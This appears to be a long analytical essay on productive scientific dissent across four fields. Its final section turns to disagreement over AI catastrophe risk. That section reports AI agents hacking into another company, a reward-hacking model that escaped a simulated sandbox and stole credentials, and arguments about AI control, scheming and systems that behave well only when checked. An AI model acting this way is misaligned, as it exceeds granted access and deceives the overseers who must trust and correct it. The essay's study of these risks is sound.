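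A scientist's skill gives her leverage only over people who want to know the answer. Hall should have had leverage that most critics lack, because few researchers can run controlled feeding trials like his. He also agreed with Kennedy about most things, yet one inconvenient result was apparently enough to spoil their relationship.

Climate scientists had less reason to hope for support. Dessler and Kopp note that the government shut down the website of its national climate assessments a month before the working group's report came out. Curry said "good riddance to much of this" about the administration's cuts to climate research, though she wanted to protect weather data and forecasts. Scientists wrote the 400-page reply on top of their other work, which is the burden Biddle and Leuschner had in mind when they warned about unhelpful objections. Still, some of the working group's objections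 deserved an answer, and the reply gives one in a single document.

### Whether official support settled anything

Official support has not brought either dispute closer to an end. The appeals court's ruling on the repeal of the endangerment finding will probably depend on what the Clean Air Act allows, so it would add nothing to what is known about hurricanes. In nutrition, officials kept the old limit on saturated fat but recommended foods, such as butter, that make it hard to stay within that limit. Both defenders and critics of the limit can therefore cite the official advice.

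Support from one administration can also disappear with the next. Curry compares American climate policy to a windscreen wiper, since successive presidents have joined the Paris Agreement, left it, rejoined it and left it again. She hoped the working group would help stop this. A report that a partisan appointee commissions from people he already agrees with seems more likely to prolong the reversals, because the other party has good reason to discard it. The dietary guidelines could also change with the administration, since the next edition is due around 2030, after another presidential election.

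Outside appeals did more good when dissenters asked for a test or a review than when officials endorsed their conclusions. Taubes's broadcast led to trials, one of which contradicted his view, and Teicholz's lobbying led to an independent review of how the guidelines are made. The working group could have had a similar effect if the department had recruited some of the group's critics at the start, or kept its five members together long enough to answer the comments.

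## Institutional features that went with productive dissent

Dissenters need someone able to run a test they request, or someone obliged to read a review they request. The four fields differed in how far they provided such people. Six features seem to have helped in at least one field, though none worked every time: a test that both sides accept, secure jobs and independent funding, a second country or discipline outside the majority's influence, open data, a duty to answer criticism on the record, and reports that show how widely opinions differ.

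### A test both sides accept

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents do research together after agreeing on the question, the method and what each result would mean. Scientists who dislike a result can usually complain that the experiment was the wrong one, but this is harder if they helped to design it.

Geologists arrived at something similar by accident. Allan Cox and Richard Doell, who had doubted that continents move, dated reversals of the earth's magnetic field without meaning to help the theory. When the magnetic stripes on the sea floor matched those dates in 1966, nobody could fairly say that believers in drift had produced the dates. By contrast, Gary Taubes's organisation and Kevin Hall apparently never agreed how large an effect would count, and their study changed few minds.

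In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez set out together to resolve a conflict between their findings. Latham kept finding that people work equally well towards a goal whether a supervisor sets it or they help to choose it, while Erez kept finding that they do worse when a supervisor sets it. They asked Edwin Locke, a friend of both, to act as referee, and ran a series of experiments together. Much of the difference arose because supervisors in Latham's studies had explained why the goal was reasonable, whereas those in Erez's had simply announced it.

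A later dispute was about whether happiness keeps rising with income. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stops rising at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a phone app to ask more than 33,000 working Americans how they felt at random moments, found no such limit. He and Kahneman reanalysed Killingsworth's data, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and published the result in 2023. Happiness kept rising with income for most people but levelled off at around $100,000 among the unhappiest 15 to 20%. The 2010 questions had detected misery well but had not distinguished well between contented and very happy people, so Kahneman and Deaton had applied a real pattern among unhappy people too widely.

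Other collaborations don't settle the disagreement. In 2025 a large team reported a test of two theories of consciousness. One places consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain, and the other gives the front a central role. Supporters of both had approved the predictions before the team recorded brain activity in 256 people. Some of each theory's predictions failed, but its leading supporters kept it. Kahneman, who took part in several such projects, said in a 2022 lecture that opponents hardly ever change their minds about anything important.

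He may be right, but onlookers can still learn which predictions failed. The published examples probably make the method look more successful than it is, since opponents who can't agree on a design have nothing to publish. The method also suits narrow questions best. Latham and Erez disagreed about something they could test on volunteers in an afternoon, but no experiment of that size would settle whether butter causes heart attacks.

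### Secure posts and independent money

Tenure protects critics from the people they criticise, and so does money from a funder with no preferred result. Both also give critics time, which they need because most of these disputes lasted far longer than a postdoctoral position. Edward Irving's post in Canberra gave him the years he needed to measure enough Australian rocks.

Reginald Daly had just as much security at Harvard but persuaded few American geologists. A secure post lets dissenters speak, but others can still ignore them, and they might choose not to use that freedom. Judith Curry had tenure when she gave up on changing climate science from the inside.

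The best evidence on the effects of secure funding comes from biomedicine. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two kinds of American funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, supports chosen scientists for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failures. The National Institutes of Health usually pays for a specified project over a shorter period. The study covered 73 Hughes investigators and 393 scientists who had won similar early-career prizes. After adjusting for past performance, it found that Hughes funding roughly doubled the number of papers among the most cited 1%, though the Hughes investigators also published more flops.

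The institute picks people it expects to do well, so it may have spotted promise that the economists could not measure. Original work is also not quite the same as dissent. But the flops make the result more believable, because people who risk less by failing should fail more often.

Instead of relying on real dissenters, an institution could ask one of its own members to argue the other side. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues tested this substitute in experiments published in 2001. Members of small groups heard objections to their shared view from either someone who really disagreed or a devil's advocate, whom the experimenters had openly assigned to disagree. People who had heard the devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

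In another experiment, Nemeth's team tested whether insincerity was the problem by comparing a real dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose own opinion the group did not know, one who agreed with the assigned position and one who disagreed with it. The real dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of them. The advocate who agreed with the position may have done worse because the group could not tell whether she would have had the courage to argue for it unasked.

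Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar in 2002 with about 200 employees and managers, who worked on a business case in groups and then chose further articles to read. Groups whose members all preferred the same option mostly picked articles that supported it. A devil's advocate reduced this bias, but real disagreement reduced it more. An earlier review of experiments on business decisions also found that an appointed critic is better than none. These studies lasted hours, and nobody has shown that real disagreement keeps its advantage when colleagues argue for twenty years. But they do suggest that a field that has lost its dissenters cannot easily replace them by having people take turns as critic.

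### A second country or discipline

Leading specialists can deny a critic a job, a grant or publication only where they influence those decisions. American geologists had no such influence over the researchers measuring old rocks in Newcastle and Canberra. Independence from the majority does not produce evidence by itself, though. Peter Woit is paid by a mathematics department, where string theorists do not control his salary, but he has no experiment to offer them.

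The deaths of leading biomedical researchers provide a natural experiment on how far such figures keep outsiders away. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that outsiders publish more in a subfield after a leading scientist in it dies. They began with 12,935 elite life scientists, of whom 452 had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They mapped each scientist's subfields with a medical library's tool that groups papers by subject, not by citations or collaboration. They then compared the subfields of scientists who had died with similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

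The star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Azoulay and colleagues excluded the star's own papers from both counts. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so their decline reduced the subfield's output by roughly 2%, while everyone else's increase raised it by nearly 8%. The net gain of about 5% was too imprecise to mean much on its own. The change in who was publishing was much clearer, and it grew over the following years.

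The increase was largest among the most highly cited papers. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on more recent research and mostly did not build on the star's work. This suggests the subfield had been missing something, although it does not show the star had been wrong.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that star scientists had used grants or journals to block rivals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star in the star's own field. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's close collaborators influenced funding or publication, or where the researchers formed a close-knit group.

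Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics and high-energy physics. String theory has something in common with both. Biomedical researchers can also move into a neighbouring subfield and use much the same laboratory, whereas a physicist who wants to work on strings must first spend years learning the mathematics.

### Open data

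When measurements are public, a critic can look for mistakes without permission from whoever may have made them. Frank Wentz and Carl Mears found the errors in the satellite temperature record this way. But physicists still disagree about the string landscape, even though they share the same equations.

Critics often can't get data that isn't public. In 2006 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reported that they had asked for the data behind 141 recent papers in leading psychology journals. All the authors had signed an agreement to share data with other qualified researchers, but 73% did not provide theirs. In 2011 Wicherts and two colleagues looked more closely at 49 of the papers and found weaker evidence and more mistakes in the reported statistics where the authors had not shared their data.

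Secrecy may not have caused the mistakes, since researchers who keep tidy records may both make fewer errors and find it easier to share their data. Even so, the findings are a problem for anyone who relies on voluntary sharing, because the data that most need checking seem to be the hardest to get.

Requests for data or code can also be used against scientists, as when a congressman demanded Michael Mann's code. If everyone in a field is expected to publish data with the paper, critics don't have to ask for it and politicians have less to demand.

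### A duty to answer criticism on the record

Specialists can normally ignore a criticism at no cost to themselves. This was the failure Longino had in mind when she required uptake as well as a place to publish. The IPCC has gone further than most scientific bodies in making authors respond. Its reports go through review in several steps:

1. The authors send a first draft to outside experts. Anybody can register as a reviewer by declaring relevant expertise, so sceptics can take part.
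2. The authors revise the draft and send it to experts again, and this time to governments as well.
3. Reviewers tie each comment to a page and line. The authors are expected to write a reply to each one, which may accept the point, reject it with a reason or explain how they have dealt with it.
4. Each chapter has review editors, specialists who did not write it. They check that the authors have considered the substantive comments and that the text reflects genuine controversies.
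5. Governments comment on the final draft of the summary before they meet to approve it line by line.
6. Once the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the replies.

For the IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science, reviewers sent 23,462 comments on the first draft and 51,387 on the second, and governments sent 3,158 on the final draft. The total was 78,007, or about 333 for each of the 234 authors. Many replies are only a few words long, but readers can look up a particular critic's comment and the reply to check whether the IPCC ignored it, which is more than most journals allow.

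Reviewers have no veto, and the authors judge criticism of their own work, so a bad reply can go uncorrected. In its 2007 report on the effects of climate change, the IPCC stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. The date was badly wrong. Reviewers had queried the passage, but the authors left it in. The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010, and an international review of its procedures that year attributed the mistake partly to the handling of those comments. Outsiders could see how the error had survived because the replies to reviewers were published.

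Clear rules also protect authors. In 1996 the Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group, and others accused IPCC authors of deleting doubts from a chapter after its reviewers had seen it, which some critics called "scientific cleansing". The authors answered that they had made the changes in response to comments, as the rules required. Edwards and Schneider (1997) examined the dispute in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, though Stephen Schneider was not neutral, since he worked on IPCC reports himself. The IPCC introduced review editors for its next report, so future authors had someone else who could confirm how they had handled comments.

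Most scientific criticism appears in journals instead, and its most formal kind is a letter about a published paper. For *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024) collected more than 3,000 such letters from *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) and a family of physics journals. They matched each criticised paper with an uncriticised one of similar age and citation count from the same journal and field, and followed both for three years after the letter.

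The letters made no detectable difference to citations in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* or the leading physics journal. In the other physics journals, criticised papers received slightly more citations than their matches, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also compared the lead authors' careers over the five years before and after the letter with those of similar scientists, and found no clear change in how much the criticised authors published or were cited. These results may reassure young researchers who fear a public correction, but they are less encouraging for anyone hoping to correct the literature.

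Few readers seem to notice the letters. In the first years after publication, only about 10% of the papers citing a criticised article from the three general journals also cited the criticism, and that share then fell. For the physics journals, the share started at about 15%. Researchers who cited the letter tended to work on topics closest to the original paper, while those from more distant fields, who were least able to spot the problem themselves, tended to miss it.

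Citations are a crude measure, because a reader can cite a paper in order to disagree with it. Chen and colleagues also checked a sample of the letters by hand and found that about a third of those from *PNAS* did not qualify as criticisms. Even so, a journal prints criticism separately and leaves the original paper as it was, whereas an IPCC author who accepts a criticism changes the text that everyone will read. Chen and colleagues also mention earlier research in which scientists did revise their beliefs after a replication contradicted the original study, so a new test may persuade people whom a letter does not.

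### Reports that show the spread of opinion

When a committee publishes one agreed figure, a member who disagrees must either sign or leave, and readers can't see how many members had doubts. Expert elicitation avoids both problems by recording each expert's own probabilities in a structured interview or survey.

In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 climate experts. They asked each one for a full probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Each expert gave a best estimate, the highest and lowest values that seemed possible, and the chances in between. According to Morgan's *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty* (2003), such a protocol takes months to develop and each interview is likely to last several hours. Interviewers commonly ask for the extremes first, because people who start from a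 best guess tend to stay too close to it.

Fifteen of the 16 experts largely agreed. The other put the warming at well under 1°C and gave a very narrow range. Morgan and Keith printed all 16 distributions in one chart, so readers can see both the outlying estimate and that only one expert held it.

An average would have hidden this disagreement. If 15 experts say 2.5°C and one says 0.5°C, the mean is 2.4°C, a figure that nobody gave and that looks like mild agreement. *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (Keith, 1996) addresses this problem. *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty*, a US government report by Morgan, Dowlatabadi and colleagues, advises analysts to work out what each expert's view would imply for a decision before combining them, since a lone dissenter may be right. Later evidence has gone heavily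 against this dissenter, whose estimate is far below the IPCC's range.

The same experts disagreed far more about how warming would change the temperature difference between the poles and the equator. Some expected it to grow and others expected it to shrink. This change is closely related to climate sensitivity, which climate scientists had discussed much more often. Some of their agreement about sensitivity may therefore have come from hearing the same range for years, although they also had more research on it.

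A later elicitation found a wider range of views among experts than the IPCC gave in its 2007 report. Morgan and colleagues asked 24 experts how strongly aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, affect the earth's energy balance, and compared their answers with the report. Even on a generous reading of the IPCC's range, 13 of the 24 thought the effect could fall below the lower end and 7 thought it could exceed the upper end. The IPCC's guidance had warned its authors that groups tend to converge on a value and become overconfident in it. Experts interviewed alone have no group to converge with, and interviewers usually do not reveal who gave which answer, although colleagues in so small a field can often guess.

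Giving probabilities as numbers also helps experts notice disagreements they would miss if they used only words. In 1997 Morgan asked senior scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency what probabilities they would attach to the word "likely" when discussing whether a chemical causes cancer. The lowest probability that counted as likely varied between advisers by a factor of about 10,000. Some would have called a risk likely that others would have called unlikely. By its 2001 report, the IPCC was defining such words numerically, with "likely" meaning a chance of 66 to 90%.

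Elicitation has weaknesses too. Experts are usually overconfident, and a guess can look precise when drawn as a curve. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* questions whether probabilities can represent everything climate scientists are unsure about. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, considers elicitation a useful addition to other evidence, but only on topics that have real experts.

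Recording a dissent does not make anyone act on it. John Yudkin got his objection into a British government report in 1974, and it had little visible effect. Asking experts for their judgments is more useful if it also identifies what to measure next. Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 leading climate scientists for *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010), and all 14 named the response of clouds as the largest source of their uncertainty about future warming. Richard Lindzen's dissent was also about clouds, so he was disputing an important question, whether or not his answer was right.

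### The four fields compared

The table covers geology from about 1950 to 1970 and the other fields over the whole of their disputes. Many entries are matters of judgement.

| Feature | Geology | String theory | Climate science | Nutrition science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test both sides accept | Yes, from 1966 | No | Yes for past temperatures, less so for future warming | Partly: short feeding studies but no decisive diet trial |
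| Secure posts and independent money | Yes, in Britain and Australia | Yes, for a few | Yes, for the best-known dissenters | For some, but Kilmer McCully lost his post |
| Country or discipline beyond the majority's reach | Yes, physics departments abroad | Partly: mathematics departments and the Perimeter Institute | Partly: privately funded physicists at Berkeley Earth | Partly: Yudkin's department in London |
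| Open data | Partly: published magnetic maps, but some naval data stayed secret | Yes, but no decisive measurements | Mostly | Often not |
| Duty to answer on the record | No | No | Yes, in IPCC reports | Little |
| Reports that show the spread of opinion | No | No | Yes, in part | Rarely |

Geology and climate science had the clearest corrections. In both fields, dissenters had secure support, somewhere to work outside the majority's control, at least some public data, and a measurement that could count against them. String theorists and their critics have most of these but lack such a measurement, and their dispute has progressed least. Nutrition scientists have had some of all four but not enough, and have been especially short of large trials with published data.

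Geologists settled their dispute without a duty to answer or a report on the spread of opinion, so neither feature is necessary for correcting an error. Both may still help scientists state their uncertainty, which is what climate scientists have mostly used them for. Secure posts appear in every column, including those of the unresolved disputes, so they are not enough to resolve a dispute.

None of this proves that the features caused the outcomes. With six features and only four fields, coincidences are easy to find. Suppose geology and climate science count as successes and the other two as failures, and a feature has no influence on success, so that a coin toss decides whether it appears in each field. The chance that it appears in both successes and neither failure is 1 in 16. With six such features, the chance that at least one fits this pattern is 1 − (15/16)^6, or about 32%.

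The features also depend on one another and on the subject. The US Navy paid for both the ships and the measurements that geologists needed. A field where tests are cheap and clear will probably attract independent funders and produce more data to share, so easy measurement could explain several rows of the table. The link between tests and productive dissent is also partly true by definition, because any dissent that leads a field to run a test counts as productive.

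Choosing the features after learning how the disputes ended makes the pattern look even stronger. Experiments could test at least some of these features more reliably. For example, a journal could display critical letters at the top of the original article for a random half of the papers that receive them, and count how many later authors acknowledge the criticism.

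## Who disagrees about AI catastrophe, and what they have done

People who study AI have never agreed on the chance of a catastrophe, so the dissenters are harder to identify than they were in geology or climate science. Machine-learning researchers, who build and test AI systems, mostly give lower estimates than AI safety researchers, who try to stop those systems from doing serious harm. About a quarter of machine-learning researchers put the chance at 1% or less, which would sound eccentric at an AI safety workshop.

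### What each group estimates

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors at leading machine-learning conferences since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, run in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the detailed results and dates their publication to September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents newer answers from a standing panel of AI experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

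Recent figures for AI safety specialists are scarcer. The best come from 59 attendees of a February 2026 summit for leaders in work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

| Who answered | When | Number | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors | December 2024 | 1,580 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
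| Existential-risk and AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with no cause specified | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | May–June 2026 | Not in the summary | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, at some point before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Delphi experts | Late 2025 | 272 | One of 24 AI risks leads to, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |

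These answers are about different events. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and nobody died, the machine-learning authors and the people at the summit would count that as a catastrophe, but the institute's panel would not. If AI helped start a plague that killed a billion people, and humanity recovered, only the panel and the Delphi experts would count it as one. The Delphi threshold is also much easier to reach. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

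The panel's figures depend on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. Someone who gave the rapid scenario a one in four chance, and treated everything else as slow, would arrive at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance. The institute corrected its report after readers of *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, found a problem with how it had worded such a figure.

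Estimates also depend on the deadline. Evan Hubinger leads research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. If the risk stayed the same every year, 10% a decade would add up to about 54% by 2100. If nearly all the danger fell in the next ten years, the total would stay close to 10%. Hubinger would have to answer at least 10% to the machine-learning authors' question, but his statement doesn't show whether he would say 15% or 60%.

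Even small changes in wording can produce inconsistent answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported AI Impacts' previous survey, of 2,778 researchers in 2023. The median answer was 5% among those asked about AI causing human extinction or similar disempowerment, and 10% among those asked about this happening because humans could not control AI. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than a disaster with any cause, so at least one group was not giving careful probabilities.

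Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that questions framed like this promote the idea of an existential threat. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question got similar answers, and that 95% of the people who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the last page. That completion rate addresses concerns about people who might have given up halfway, but not about the nine in ten who did not respond to the 2024 invitation.

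People in the same group also disagree widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of what is apparently the 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. At the summit, individual answers ran from 5% to 95%. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60 to 80%, some respondents thought the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and others declined to guess. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in one interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, but that 10% within a decade is not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill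 Humans*.

People can also consider a catastrophe possible without worrying about it much. In a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as the main one, Portfolio reports. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which seems to describe the same survey, concludes that researchers' worries are more immediate and more varied. A high estimate of the risk does not commit anyone to a policy either. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% of researchers would have felt most optimistic about faster development over the next five years, 34% about slower development and 29% about the current pace.

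Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts offers a partial explanation for the disagreement. He found two broad camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Most respondents (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such ideas. Field took this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but it may equally be that people who find the subject unconvincing don't bother to learn its vocabulary.

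### Two directions and four routes

The majority view on AI catastrophe differs between groups, so one person can be a dissenter in one group and conventional in another. The table sorts some of the best-known dissenters by what they think others get wrong and by what they did about it.

| Route | Thinks others exaggerate the danger | Thinks others underestimate it or fail to act on it |
|---|---|---|
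| Arguing inside | Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who have all done safety research | John Wentworth, who thinks the field avoids its hardest problem, and Hubinger |
| Rival programme | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology | The early AI safety institutes |
| Leaving | The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work | Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic |
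| Outside appeal | Heidy Khlaaf, who criticises extinction forecasts in the press | AI company employees who sign open letters |

### Arguing inside AI safety

Belrose and Pope argued in a 2023 essay, *AI Is Easy to Control*, that a catastrophic AI takeover is about 1% likely, mainly because developers have far more power over an AI system than parents or governments have over a person. Developers can read every number inside the system, change any of them, test it in as many invented situations as they like, and use training to strengthen whatever produced good behaviour. Critics usually answer that developers can only reward behaviour they see. A system that behaves well because it expects to be checked would earn the same rewards as a trustworthy one, and reading all its numbers helps only if somebody can interpret them.

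Turner had supplied one of the arguments he later criticised. In 2021 he and colleagues proved that in many simple simulated worlds, the best strategy for most goals involves keeping options open, which includes staying switched on. Others cited the theorem as evidence that advanced AI would seek power. Turner, who went on to work at Google DeepMind, objected that the theorem applies to perfect strategies, whereas developers train networks bit by bit and may never produce one that follows a perfect strategy. He still worries about AI, but for other reasons.

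Wentworth, an independent researcher, considers catastrophe likely and directs much of his criticism at others who worry about it. In a December 2024 essay he compared them to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is there. In his view, alignment researchers choose problems on which they can make visible progress, and students and funders follow, although little of this work would help control a system far more intelligent than people. A month later he criticised AI control, a popular approach that aims to get useful work out of early AI systems even if they are secretly hostile. He thinks the bigger danger is that companies will ask early systems how to make their successors safe and accept wrong answers that look right.

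His complaint resembles Smolin's about string theory, and his colleagues can give much the same reply as Carroll, that they work where they are getting results. Neither side can point to a measurement that would show whether the neglected problem can be solved.

Other people in the field give very high estimates and keep working in it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. A reader who expects regulation could therefore accept his estimate without being very worried.

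In 2023 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI. A journalist could have reported either number as his p(doom). According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This sounds more urgent, but "meaningful" is no more precise than "likely", and Morgan's government advisers disagreed by a factor of 10,000 about what "likely" meant.

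### AI safety's separate institutions

AI safety began as a rival programme. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently, David Krueger of the University of Montreal says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Researchers who took the danger seriously built their own training courses, institutes and places to publish. Much of the money comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible per dollar. The largest donor, Coefficient Giving, has granted more than $205 million in this area since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of these donors more believable.

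The arrangement gave researchers the kind of freedom that Runcorn found at Newcastle, but it also cut them off from critics. Many publish first on LessWrong, an online forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, researchers have to earn existing members' trust, for example by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment is not enough. Longino would approve of judging people by their work instead of their rank, but these judges are likely to share the assumptions that an outside critic wants to question.

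In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they did not know how to write such papers or were too busy. A better reason is that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and a new AI model can appear in that time.

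Specialists have pointed to problems that this isolation may have made worse. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a network do, keep rediscovering known methods. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues worry about experiments on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its users. They compare these experiments with studies from about 50 years ago in which researchers read too much into the signs that apes made. They also note that a small, close-knit group wrote most of the scheming papers. They take the risk seriously and want more rigorous experiments, so their dissent concerns the quality of the evidence and not necessarily the danger.

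In line with Zollman's model, isolation helped AI safety researchers keep working on a question that most academics had dropped. But these researchers are closely connected to one another. Many work in the same few buildings, move between the same employers and depend on the same donors, so a mistake that persuades some of them can soon persuade most.

Researchers inside AI companies face a different constraint on what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people chose. A former researcher there said the company set a much lower standard for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. If they are right, outsiders who read only the company's papers will underestimate how worried its staff are.

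Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the opposite view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) predicts that AI will change society over decades, roughly as electricity did, because organisations adopt inventions slowly, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. They think people can keep control with methods engineers already use for hazardous systems, such as restricted permissions, audits and automatic cut-offs. They expect that nobody will give an AI system important decisions until it has proved reliable on smaller ones. They decline to estimate a probability of catastrophe because they see no sound way to calculate it. They have an essay, a newsletter and a few collaborators, which amount to a rival programme only in a loose sense.

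Safety researchers answer that a system could behave well on small tasks in order to get bigger ones, and that it may also gain access nobody granted. The Los Angeles Times notes that in the summer of 2026 about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. The incident was far from a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that AI would cause no accidents. But it is evidence against relying on people to decide what an AI system can access.

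### The founders of Mechanize

Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI, an institute that measures AI progress, before they announced Mechanize in April 2025. The company makes simulated workplaces in which AI systems can practise office tasks. Some people in AI safety felt betrayed, because donors worried about AI had paid for much of Epoch's research.

The founders disagreed with many former colleagues about the danger, but they did not present their move mainly as a protest. Their announcement stressed the size of the market, since workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year. With such an attractive alternative, it is hard to know whether they would have left over the disagreement alone. They also don't seem to think they have abandoned the subject. A sponsored notice in Hanania's article describes alignment as "perhaps the most important issue of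 our time" and invites readers who want to help to apply to Mechanize, which offers software engineers $300,000 to $400,000 a year.

Later in 2025 the founders published an essay, *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*. It mainly criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everybody. The founders complained that nothing researchers could observe beforehand would count against this theory. If today's AI systems behave well, its supporters can say that the systems are not yet intelligent enough to matter. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, makes a similar objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims must be falsifiable.

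Yudkowsky and Soares had already replied in the book that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. You can be sure that a strong chess program will beat you without knowing any of its moves. This is a good answer to people who demand a detailed story of how everyone dies, but a weaker defence of the whole theory, because we know that the chess program is trying to win and have seen it win thousands of times. The founders of Mechanize doubt that an AI would have aims so opposed to ours.

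Experiments can test parts of that question before any catastrophe. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* describes one where Anthropic trained a model in an environment that let it exploit weaknesses in how it earned rewards. In later tests, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer, and stole credentials to complete its task. Training can therefore produce behaviour that nobody wanted, though the researchers had made the environment exploitable to study the effect. If such behaviour became rarer as models grew more capable, that would be evidence for Mechanize's side, and both sides could agree in advance on how to measure it.

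### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, aged 27. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. He announced his departure on X and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to International Business Times, he thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He called for AI companies to coordinate, and raised the possibility of temporary limits on new capabilities if safety work could not keep up.

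Coxon's case is closer to a pure resignation in protest than Curry's or Hall's. He gave his reasons immediately, he was far from retirement, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested.

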